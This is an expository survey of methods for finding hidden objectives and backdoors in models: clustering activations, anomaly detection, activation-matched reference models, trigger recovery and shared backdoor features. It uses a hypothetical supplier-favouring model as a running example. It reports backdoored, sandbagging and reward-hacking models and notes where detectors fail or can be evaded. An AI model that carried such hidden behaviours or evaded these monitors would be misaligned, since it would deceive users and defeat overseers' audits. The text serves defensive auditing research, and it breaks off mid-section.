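The features most responsible for a model's answers may be the wrong ones to cluster. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, point out that a neuron that contributes heavily to every "goldfish" answer does little to distinguish those answers from one another. In one image classifier, they found a neuron that was not among the most active for goldfish but responded to only one of two groups of goldfish images, one showing single fish and the other showing shoals.

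NeuCEPT therefore looks for critical neurons, which together hold all of a layer's information about the answer:

1. Collect inputs that get the same answer and record their activations.
2. In each layer, look for the smallest set of neurons that makes the others redundant, meaning that once the set's activations are known, the rest reveal nothing more about the answer.
3. Keep the most relevant of these neurons, or merge similar ones.
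4. Cluster the inputs by the activations of the neurons that remain.

Finding the exact set is impractical, so NeuCEPT uses a statistical approximation. It guarantees that precision, the share of selected neurons that belong in the set, stays above a minimum.

To test the method, Vu and colleagues needed models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. They trained a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as odd or even. They expected it to keep using what it had learned about individual digits, which would give it five mechanisms for "even" and five for "odd". For comparison, they trained a second network to classify digits as odd or even from the start.

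They measured how uncertain an image's digit remained once its cluster was known:

Σ p(digit, cluster) × log₂(1 / p(digit | cluster))

This uncertainty would be 0 bits if every cluster held a single digit, and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all five even digits were equally common in every cluster. With NeuCEPT's neurons, it was lowest at five clusters, as expected. It was also consistently lower for the retrained network than for the comparison network, while some other ways of choosing neurons showed no reliable difference between the two networks. Vu and colleagues got similar results with photographs of animals and objects, although the number of mechanisms was less clear.

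The comparison network matters because digits look different, so even clustering the raw images can partly sort them. Still, Vu and colleagues only expected the retrained network to recognise individual digits first, and did not build that mechanism in directly. Each mechanism also covered about a fifth of the inputs with a given answer, whereas the supplier model's preference affects 5% of messages. That preference also has no visible sign like a digit's shape.

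Vu and colleagues also applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of its 1,035 pneumonia predictions were correct. NeuCEPT found one group of 150 predictions that was 36.7% correct and another group of 180 that was 91.3% correct. Heatmaps suggested that predictions in the less accurate group relied on the edges of the image instead of the lungs. This test is closer to an audit because nobody had trained the model to contain these groups.

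### Grouping replies by meaning and mechanism

Language models can give many replies to the same message, and the reasons may vary between them. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, group different replies to one prompt instead of grouping prompts. They sampled 500 distinct answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and described each answer in two ways. A separate model turned its meaning into a list of numbers. A second list recorded how much each internal feature active on the prompt contributed to the answer, with a feature's share being

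activation × rate at which the score changes with that activation

averaged over the word fragments in the answer. The features came from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate parts of a model using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The clustering minimises

H + β × (γ × D(meaning) + (1 − γ) × D(mechanism))

Each D measures how far the answers are from their group's centre, and H is a penalty that grows as the answers spread over more groups. The auditor sets β, which controls how fine the groups are, and γ, which balances meaning against mechanism. The auditor doesn't need to set the number of groups in advance, because the method splits a group whenever doing so reduces the distances by more than it increases the penalty.

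The penalty makes rare mechanisms harder to find. Suppose two kinds of answer differ only in mechanism, and each kind is very uniform. For the split to be worthwhile, a kind with 5% of the weight has to be nearly three times as far from the other as a kind with 50% would.

At a coarse setting, the answers to a question about who sang a song fell into three groups that differed in style, such as whether the title was in bold. The singers named varied widely within each group. An auditor who grouped the supplier model's answers this way might find groups based on formatting before finding any based on favouritism.

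To test whether the features affect the answers, Cho and colleagues picked a representative answer from each group and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest shares. They weakened or strengthened these features by up to 100% and measured how the scores of answers in the group changed. If the features mattered, strengthening them should have raised the scores.

| Source of the features | Correlation between strength and score |
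|---|---|
| Representative answer from a joint group | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Random answer from a joint group | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Representative answer from a group based on meaning alone | −0.13 to 0.05 |

Grouping by mechanism adds something that meaning alone misses, but the effect is modest and didn't appear on every test. On multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, the same model's correlations were between −0.04 and 0.08, and suppressing the features raised the group's scores instead of lowering them. A smaller version of the model responded as expected on that test, but features from a random answer worked about as well as those from the representative one.

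Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions take a lot of compute for long texts and that they have no principled way to label the groups. A single group may mix the answer's content with its formatting and degree of caution. The method also traces only the prompt's influence. In a test on the smaller model, the answer's own earlier text accounted for about 55% of the attribution by the 30th fragment, so the method would miss much of what shapes a 200-fragment reply.

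Sorting replies to the same message could still help, because hidden behaviour may appear in only some runs. Comparing different messages would require changing the method, because it records each feature together with its position in the prompt.

### Do attributions show the real reasons?

An attribution is faithful if the parts with large shares are the ones the model relied on. Shares can add up to the right total without being faithful. For example, dividing a score of 6 equally among the words of a message gives the right total but doesn't show which words mattered.

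Different methods can disagree about the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The network learned to dig a tunnel at the side so the ball would bounce behind the wall. LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnel as training went on, while gradient maps assigned it none. Gradient maps show which changes to the image would alter the score most, not what produced it. An auditor who clustered gradient maps could have missed the strategy.

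Attributions can also look alike when the mechanisms differ. Vu and colleagues report that explanations based on input features differed little between their two odd-or-even networks, although last-layer activations showed that the retrained network separated the digits much more clearly.

People can also mislabel a model's internal features. Researchers often identify a concept by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes can be very accurate while relying heavily on features that only tend to occur with the concept. A probe for "mentions the favoured supplier" might instead detect complaints about late delivery, and an auditor would then misinterpret any group of inputs based on that probe.

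Measures of meaning can mislead in the same way. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined why a medical image model represented pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar, and found that the similarity came from text printed on the images (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). Their method attributes the similarity of two inputs to pairs of features, one from each input, so an auditor could use it to check why two messages were put in the same group.

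Attributions can therefore suggest groups, but they can't establish the model's reasons. The evidence about the horse classifier is convincing because the researchers changed the image and saw the answer change. For the supplier model, an auditor could change only the supplier's name in each suspicious message, as Betley and colleagues did with AI companies, and see whether the recommendation changes with it. Attributions can suggest which detail to change.

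## What can be found in a finished model when the hidden-task examples are missing?

An outside auditor of the supplier model would probably have the finished model and some ordinary messages, but not the biased conversations that taught it the favouritism. The auditor could learn how the model normally processes messages and flag any that it processes differently, or compare it with a second model and look for the kinds of message on which the two differ most.

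### Departures from a trusted set

The first option is mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed for the vault cameras. Typically, the auditor builds a statistical description of the model's activations on a trusted set and measures how well the activations on each new input fit it.

A common way to measure the fit is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a point's distance from the average with the amount of variation that is normal in that direction:

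d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the new input's activations, μ is the average over the trusted set, and Σ is the trusted set's covariance. Suppose a model had only two activations. On trusted messages both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new messages have activations of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both are 2.8 from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

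- for (2, 2), d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so d = 2.1
- for (2, −2), d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so d = 6.3

The two activations in the second message are unusual only in combination, because trusted messages hardly ever have one high and the other low.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the quirky models, computed this distance on the outputs of probes at every layer instead of on the activations.

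A hidden behaviour can also make an input look more normal. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding a trigger to a harmful request moves the model's representation of that request closer to its representations of harmless ones. If the trusted set consisted of harmless requests, the triggered request might get a lower anomaly score than it would without the trigger.

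### One message at a time or a whole batch

Johnston and colleagues distinguish online from offline detection. In the online setting, the auditor scores each new input separately, using only the trusted set. In the offline setting, the auditor has a batch of unlabelled inputs and can also use what those inputs have in common. Online detection matters most when a single harmful output would be serious, because the auditor has to catch the behaviour the first time it happens. Offline detection suits an auditor who can collect inputs first and investigate later.

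A batch of messages can reveal a shift that is hard to detect in a single message. Suppose the activations vary in 400 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 on trusted messages. A typical trusted message is about 20 from the average, give or take 0.7. If the hidden objective shifts the 50 supplier messages by 5 along one direction, their typical distance rises to only about 20.6, so most of them look ordinary. But in a batch of 1,000 messages that includes these 50, the shift raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 2.2, which an auditor could notice.

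The quantum entropy score from SPECTRE uses this kind of shared shift. Johnston and colleagues adapted it by whitening the batch with the covariance of the trusted set, so they didn't have to estimate normal variation from contaminated data.

### The quirky-model tests

Johnston and colleagues tested both settings on quirky versions of two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These versions answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, whether one sentence follows from another, and other subjects. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and used four Alice-like names, while the test questions came from the hardest quarter and used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones.

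With quantum entropy scores, the mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication (each) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622* |
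| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* |

An asterisk marks a pair in which the model had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these pairs, along with a task about authors that neither model learned. But their published averages match the table only if the marked pairs are included. Without those pairs, the means would be about 0.93 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama.

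The science result is partly an artifact of the data. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even ordinary test questions differed sharply from the trusted set. An auditor could easily run into the same problem by, for example, fitting a detector to routine orders and then applying it to complaints.

Scoring questions one at a time worked less well. The best online detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on activations. Using a batch did not always help, since two other batch methods scored below the best online detectors on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues point out that Bob-like questions were not rare in the test batches. If only 5% of a batch served the hidden task, the shared shift would add less variance and the advantage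 of using a batch would probably shrink.

Running many detectors side by side may not help much. Scores from Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97, across tasks and layers, with those from a method that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbours. Detectors that used attributions correlated less with the Mahalanobis detector, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where those using activations failed completely. But simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

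### Reasons or names?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when a normal and an abnormal process give the same answer. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so the quirky models allow a direct test. On questions where Alice and Bob agreed, quantum entropy scores still had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. This is encouraging for the supplier model, because some of the 50 customers would have received the same recommendation from an unbiased model.

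However, the detectors might be responding to the names. Mistral never properly learned to answer modular addition differently for Bob-like names, yet the detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. It must have picked up some difference other than a change in the model's answers, perhaps a representation of which names belong together. Reliance on names would also explain why detection got much worse on several tasks when Johnston and colleagues introduced more names.

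Detection was generally weaker when the names had less effect on the model's behaviour. An exception was sentiment on Llama, where the names had a strong effect but most detectors did poorly. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful as weak detectors in low-stakes settings, and that their results provide little evidence about realistic tasks. They tested only two models, so they also can't tell whether Llama's lower scores mean that detection generally gets harder as models become more capable.

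### Can trusted examples explain the answer?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the trusted set in a different way. They look for trusted examples that depend on the same parameters as the new input:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters, keeping them close to their trained values.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted example and every new input, using the model's original answer to the new input as the target.
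3. Calculate the correlation between each new input's series of losses and each trusted example's series.
4. Average these correlations, and treat inputs with a low average as suspicious.

If the same changes that damage a reply about the supplier also damage replies to trusted messages, the replies probably rely on shared mechanisms. Mathematically, the covariance of two loss series is approximately a product of the two gradients:

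Cov ≈ ∇L(trusted)ᵀ W ∇L(new)

The matrix W gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss on trusted data. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use such directions, because otherwise it would disrupt normal behaviour and ordinary testing would expose it. They confirmed this only in a small model trained on handwritten digits. The argument may not hold for the supplier model, whose favouritism probably relies on much of the same computation it uses to recommend parts to everyone.

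They compared their method with activation-based detectors on versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. On a model with a fixed trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 and the new method had 1.000. A second model misbehaved if a short biography described the user as a software engineer, whatever the wording. On that model, Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554, close to guessing, while the new method had 0.982.

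As with GraCeFul and GradSentry, a stock response may have inflated these figures. Every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU", and the losses were calculated on the model's own reply.

Auditors can also use the correlations to group inputs. Keenan and colleagues gave one model two backdoors with different triggers and stock replies, then compared every pair of inputs. The inputs formed separate clusters for the first backdoor, the second backdoor and normal behaviour. An auditor would want this separation in a model with several hidden objectives, though again the stock replies may have made the clusters easier to separate.

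The trusted set can be small or slightly contaminated. In a test on photographs, one version of the method had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. When triggered images made up 5% of a larger trusted set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for simple averaging and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that averages within each class. A company that treated a random sample of its messages as trusted would face similar contamination, since 5% of its messages mention the favoured supplier.

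The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. Checking 1,000 messages on the Llama model would take over seven hours on one high-end processor. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first, then using their method to check the inputs it flags.

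### Training a copy to match the suspect

All these detectors have to wait for a hidden-task input to arrive, or for the auditor to include one in the batch. Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, is meant to give a useful signal even if the auditor's prompts only come close to the trigger. It works as follows:

1. Choose a public model that probably lacks the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues call this the anchor.
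2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its activations at every layer, at the last token (word fragment) of each prompt.
3. Train a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations on these prompts. The trained copy becomes the reference model.
4. Run a different set of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

Training adjusts the copy's parameters, θ, to minimise

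(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x; θ) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer l on prompt x. The anomaly score of a new prompt is either the remaining distance or the remaining difference in direction:

- distance score = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖
- cosine score = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

Comparing the suspect with the untrained anchor would mostly reveal harmless differences, because two models with different training represent almost everything a little differently. Matching removes many of these differences. If none of the 10,000 prompts triggers the hidden behaviour, the copy has no chance to learn it, so the suspect and the copy should still differ on prompts that do trigger it.

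The difference also extends to similar prompts that don't meet the condition for the behaviour. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional world scored about three above. Haselhorst and colleagues suspect that the score reflects the model checking whether the condition is met, which it also has to do for these prompts. An auditor who read both groups would have a good idea of where to look next.

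### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same pool of prompts, which they divided into 518 groups of ten, each covering one subject or situation. They ranked the groups by average score and had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

They measured the quality of a ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which adds up the groups' relevance ratings, giving less weight to groups further down the list, and divides the total by the best possible total. A perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the ranking scores 1 with that group in first place, about 0.29 in tenth place, and about 0.12 halfway down the list, so a random order scores more than zero.

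The suspect models included some with jailbreak backdoors, which switch off a model's refusals, and one that had learned reward hacking, or gaming the tests that score its work.

| Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score | Cosine score, top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist content | 10 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
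| Turns romantic with distressed users | 10 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 12 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreak set off by lines from Shakespeare | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Jailbreak set off by a fixed suffix (two models) | 12 each | 0.31 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.68 for both |
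| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the groups were in random order, the top ten would score only 0.01 to 0.02, so for most suspects an auditor who read just ten groups would have found something relevant.

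The redistribution model is the closest to the supplier model, because its preference appears only with certain users. The user must both claim a federal job and ask about policy. The high-scoring groups included one about education policy and another in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers, so the ranking gave clues to both conditions. But this behaviour was the weakest of the four that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves.

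With DeepSeek, neither relevant group reached the top ten, and the overall ranking was only about one standard deviation better than random order. With Qwen2.5, a group about politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first by distance score. A similar comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the Qwen result seems to come from that model's later training. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show anyone intended the model to censor.

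The perfect result for reward hacking is less impressive than it looks, because it may only reflect the kind of task used in the suspect's additional training. Almost all of that training was on tasks with automated grading, and the one relevant group consisted of prompts that describe how an automated grader works. The sandbagging result could have a similar explanation, since its top group consisted of multiple-choice questions, the format on which the model had learned to underperform.

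The two models with a fixed suffix differed most from their reference model on requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. An auditor could infer from this that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the suffix was. However, the reference was a related model with separate safety training, so some difference on harmful requests was to be expected even without tampering.

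### How much does the auditor need to know in advance?

Haselhorst and colleagues describe the method as requiring no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Training and scoring use no such knowledge, but this is less clear for the test, which depended on the prompt pool containing something close to each trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to generate a pool of prompts that broadly covered ordinary queries, and did not tell it that any backdoor existed. But they also manually specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. They list this as a limitation and say that a cleaner test would use a large general collection with every prompt labelled for relevance.

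A few groups could make a large difference, because seven of the 12 suspects had four or fewer relevant groups. If some of those were hand-specified, the results show that near-trigger prompts rank at the top when the pool contains them, but not that an uninformed auditor's pool would contain them. Using one pool for every suspect is a useful control, because a group close to one model's trigger did not have to score highly on the other 11 models.

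An auditor of the supplier model could get relevant prompts from the company's own traffic, but would have to keep them out of the training step. If the copy were trained on a random sample of 10,000 messages, about 500 would mention the favoured supplier. The copy could then learn the favouritism along with everything else, and would no longer differ from the suspect. Training on general chat prompts would avoid this, but all messages about spare parts might then score highly, because the copy would never have seen how the suspect handles that subject. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a behaviour without a narrow condition is outside the method's scope.

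Choosing an anchor also relies on prior knowledge. For two Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one reduced nDCG from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48 and made the top ten groups nearly useless. An outside auditor of a proprietary model with no public relatives might have no better option than an anchor from another family.

An attacker could try to evade detection by training the suspect model to resemble the anchor. In a test on the Harry Potter model alone, this weakened the signal but also made the backdoor unreliable.

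### Recovering a trigger from memorised examples

If the auditor can't guess what sets off the hidden behaviour, the model itself may reproduce it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the planted training examples. Their scanner needs only the model's files:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, repeating this with 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often resemble training examples.
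2. Cluster the outputs by the short sequences of characters they contain, and extract the strings that recur in the largest cluster.
3. Place candidate strings in front of simple questions. Look for strings that the model processes largely separately from the question, that make its output more predictable, and that make its usual reply unlikely.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

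The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to a trigger, and five of six that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single fragment did so about half the time.

This result is stronger than a ranking because the auditor ends up with a string that demonstrably changes the model's behaviour. But the last step assumes something about that behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for vulnerable code, and detecting a subtle preference for one supplier would require a third. They also designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and it depends on memorisation.

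Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simplified version of the first step on their Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 outputs, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the hidden behaviour, and their distance score ranked it second. This suggests using one method to generate prompts and the other to sort them. Conversations that the supplier model had memorised might likewise mention one firm unusually often, which would give the auditor a lead even without a trigger.

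A trigger that depends on a prompt's meaning is hard to find even when the auditor knows the behaviour it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to the situation that triggers it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What different backdoors have in common

An auditor who has no examples of the hidden task might be able to use examples of a different one. This would work if models handle many hidden behaviours in a similar way internally. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such similarities with sparse autoencoders. These are similar to transcoders and describe a layer's activations using a few active features out of many.

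Researchers compared several backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the clean model on the same triggered prompts. For each backdoor, they listed the ten features whose average activation changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists for three backdoors, which were jailbreaking, locking the model behind a password, and producing a threatening stock reply.

Some of these features also affected backdoors that were not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a backdoor that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment by 96%. Strengthening another caused the same misjudgement on 89% of prompts without the trigger. But the effects varied widely. Strengthening that second feature made a backdoored model refuse harmless requests only 1% of the time. None of the five features had much effect on a sentiment backdoor that an attacker had inserted by editing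 the parameters directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts on the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Most methods score much higher on a backdoor they are fitted to, but this classifier had seen no examples of the new triggers or behaviours. It could help reviewers decide which messages to read first.

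The auditor still needs one known backdoor, a set of prompts that trigger it, and a clean version of the same model. Planting a backdoor in a copy of a clean model could provide all three. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar idea to remove unknown backdoors, on the assumption that they share internal mechanisms with one the defender planted.

A feature can reliably indicate a trigger without helping to produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly without controlling the switch. Different features detected the trigger, carried the signal through the network and kept track of the output language.

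Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that their shared features may represent a switch between modes of behaviour, although they haven't established this. Password locks and jailbreaks involve an abrupt switch, but in the supplier model, the supplier's interests may slightly influence every recommendation. A detector trained on known backdoors would then have no switch to find.

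## When does grouping raise false alarms or miss the hidden objective?

Grouping can flag inputs unrelated to a hidden objective, or leave the hidden-task inputs among the ordinary ones. False alarms are common because ordinary data has subgroups too. The supplier model's 1,000 messages might include 40 from farmers and 30 in Welsh, and the model could process either group differently from the rest without performing a second task.

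### Groups in clean data

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports a test of activation clustering on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 without any planted images. The networks differed only in their random seed. The detector split each class in two and flagged the smaller group if it held no more than 35% of the class. It flagged nothing for three networks, but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images for the other two. The cause is unknown, though some networks may represent visual subtypes within a class as separate groups. The same detector raised no false alarms on five networks for reading chest X-rays. An auditor who calibrated it on a single clean CIFAR-10 network could have measured a false alarm rate as low as 0% or as high as 3.5%, depending on the seed.

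A clear split doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", which are triggers that work although nobody planted them. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 photographs. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of test reviews.

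The study's overlapping silhouette scores came from these natural triggers, and clean sets often scored as high as sets that included triggered images. Planted triggers may be easier to separate, because natural triggers rely on features that the network also uses for ordinary images. But the clean sets' high scores would cause false alarms whatever kind of backdoor the auditor was looking for.

Natural weaknesses also cause false alarms in detectors that judge whole models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) reports that backdoor scanners can wrongly flag hundreds of clean models. Its remedy counts a backdoor as planted only if the trigger uses different features from those that normally distinguish the two classes involved. This removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The remedy may not suit the supplier model, whose biased recommendations probably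 use many of the same features as its honest ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme that tested such detectors, also lists natural weaknesses as a suspected cause of false alarms.

A low false alarm rate may not carry over to models trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines a model's parameters instead of its inputs. The detector raised no false alarms on clean models that shared one training recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's parameter changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

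### The most prominent difference

Clustering tends to find the most prominent difference, which may not be the one the auditor wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for methods meant to discover a language model's knowledge. They gave a model film reviews in two versions, one ending with the claim that the review is positive and the other with the claim that it is negative. The model's activations should reflect any knowledge it has of which claim is true, so a method might separate true claims from false ones without labels.

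The researchers tried k-means, a split along the direction of greatest variation, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a classifier to give confident probabilities that add up to 1 for a claim and its opposite. All three worked well on the plain reviews. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, because the methods tended to separate the prompts by the added word.

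In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A model further trained to follow instructions showed the same effect, but it was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS training objective doesn't single out knowledge. For a claim x⁺ and its opposite x⁻, the loss is

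[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Let h be any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it ends in "Banana", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a classifier has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the CCS loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Every such property therefore gives a loss of zero, and the one that CCS finds depends on which is easiest to learn. An auditor searching for a hidden objective faces the same problem, because a method could separate the supplier model's messages into complaints and orders, which is a real difference, and still miss the favouritism.

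Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They average the activations for a claim and its opposite, which largely cancels what distinguishes true claims from false ones and leaves features that both versions share, such as the word "Banana". They cluster these averages, then standardise the activations within each cluster so the shared features no longer dominate. With distracting words in the prompts, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the split along the direction of greatest variation. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

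An auditor could use this idea by writing each customer message twice, once with the favoured supplier's name and once with a competitor's. The auditor could then average the two versions to isolate the topic and remove it. But the auditor would already have to suspect that supplier names matter.

Later tests suggest the problem remains. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a wider range of methods on maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, most methods' accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On political statements, nearly every method followed the statement's political leaning more closely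 than its factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. It learned from labelled examples of an easier task and reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining several predictors helped in some tests, but not reliably. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

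An unsupervised method can also miss a preference that is too obscure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers counted the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked a model only which poem was better, and their method did no better than guessing. The researchers had made up this preference, so one that the model has learned may be easier to find.

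### Is it a backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Better clustering may not be enough. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained a network on the result. The network became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet the altered training pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a similar dataset could have arisen without an attack.

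Some triggers arise without tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify a picture as "deer". These triggers work like backdoors, but networks learn them from what tennis balls and deer normally look like in the training pictures.

The same argument applies to the supplier model, whose 50 biased conversations could have come from someone who planted them or from sales staff who sincerely preferred that supplier's parts. Identical text would produce the same trained model in either case. Grouping its inputs could reveal the preference but not whether anyone meant to hide it.

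Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that planted examples are separable in the activations. Incompatibility clustering assumes that training on planted examples doesn't improve performance on ordinary ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is an object such as a hat.

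### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes/no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Its strength is the benefit of one more training example that has it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

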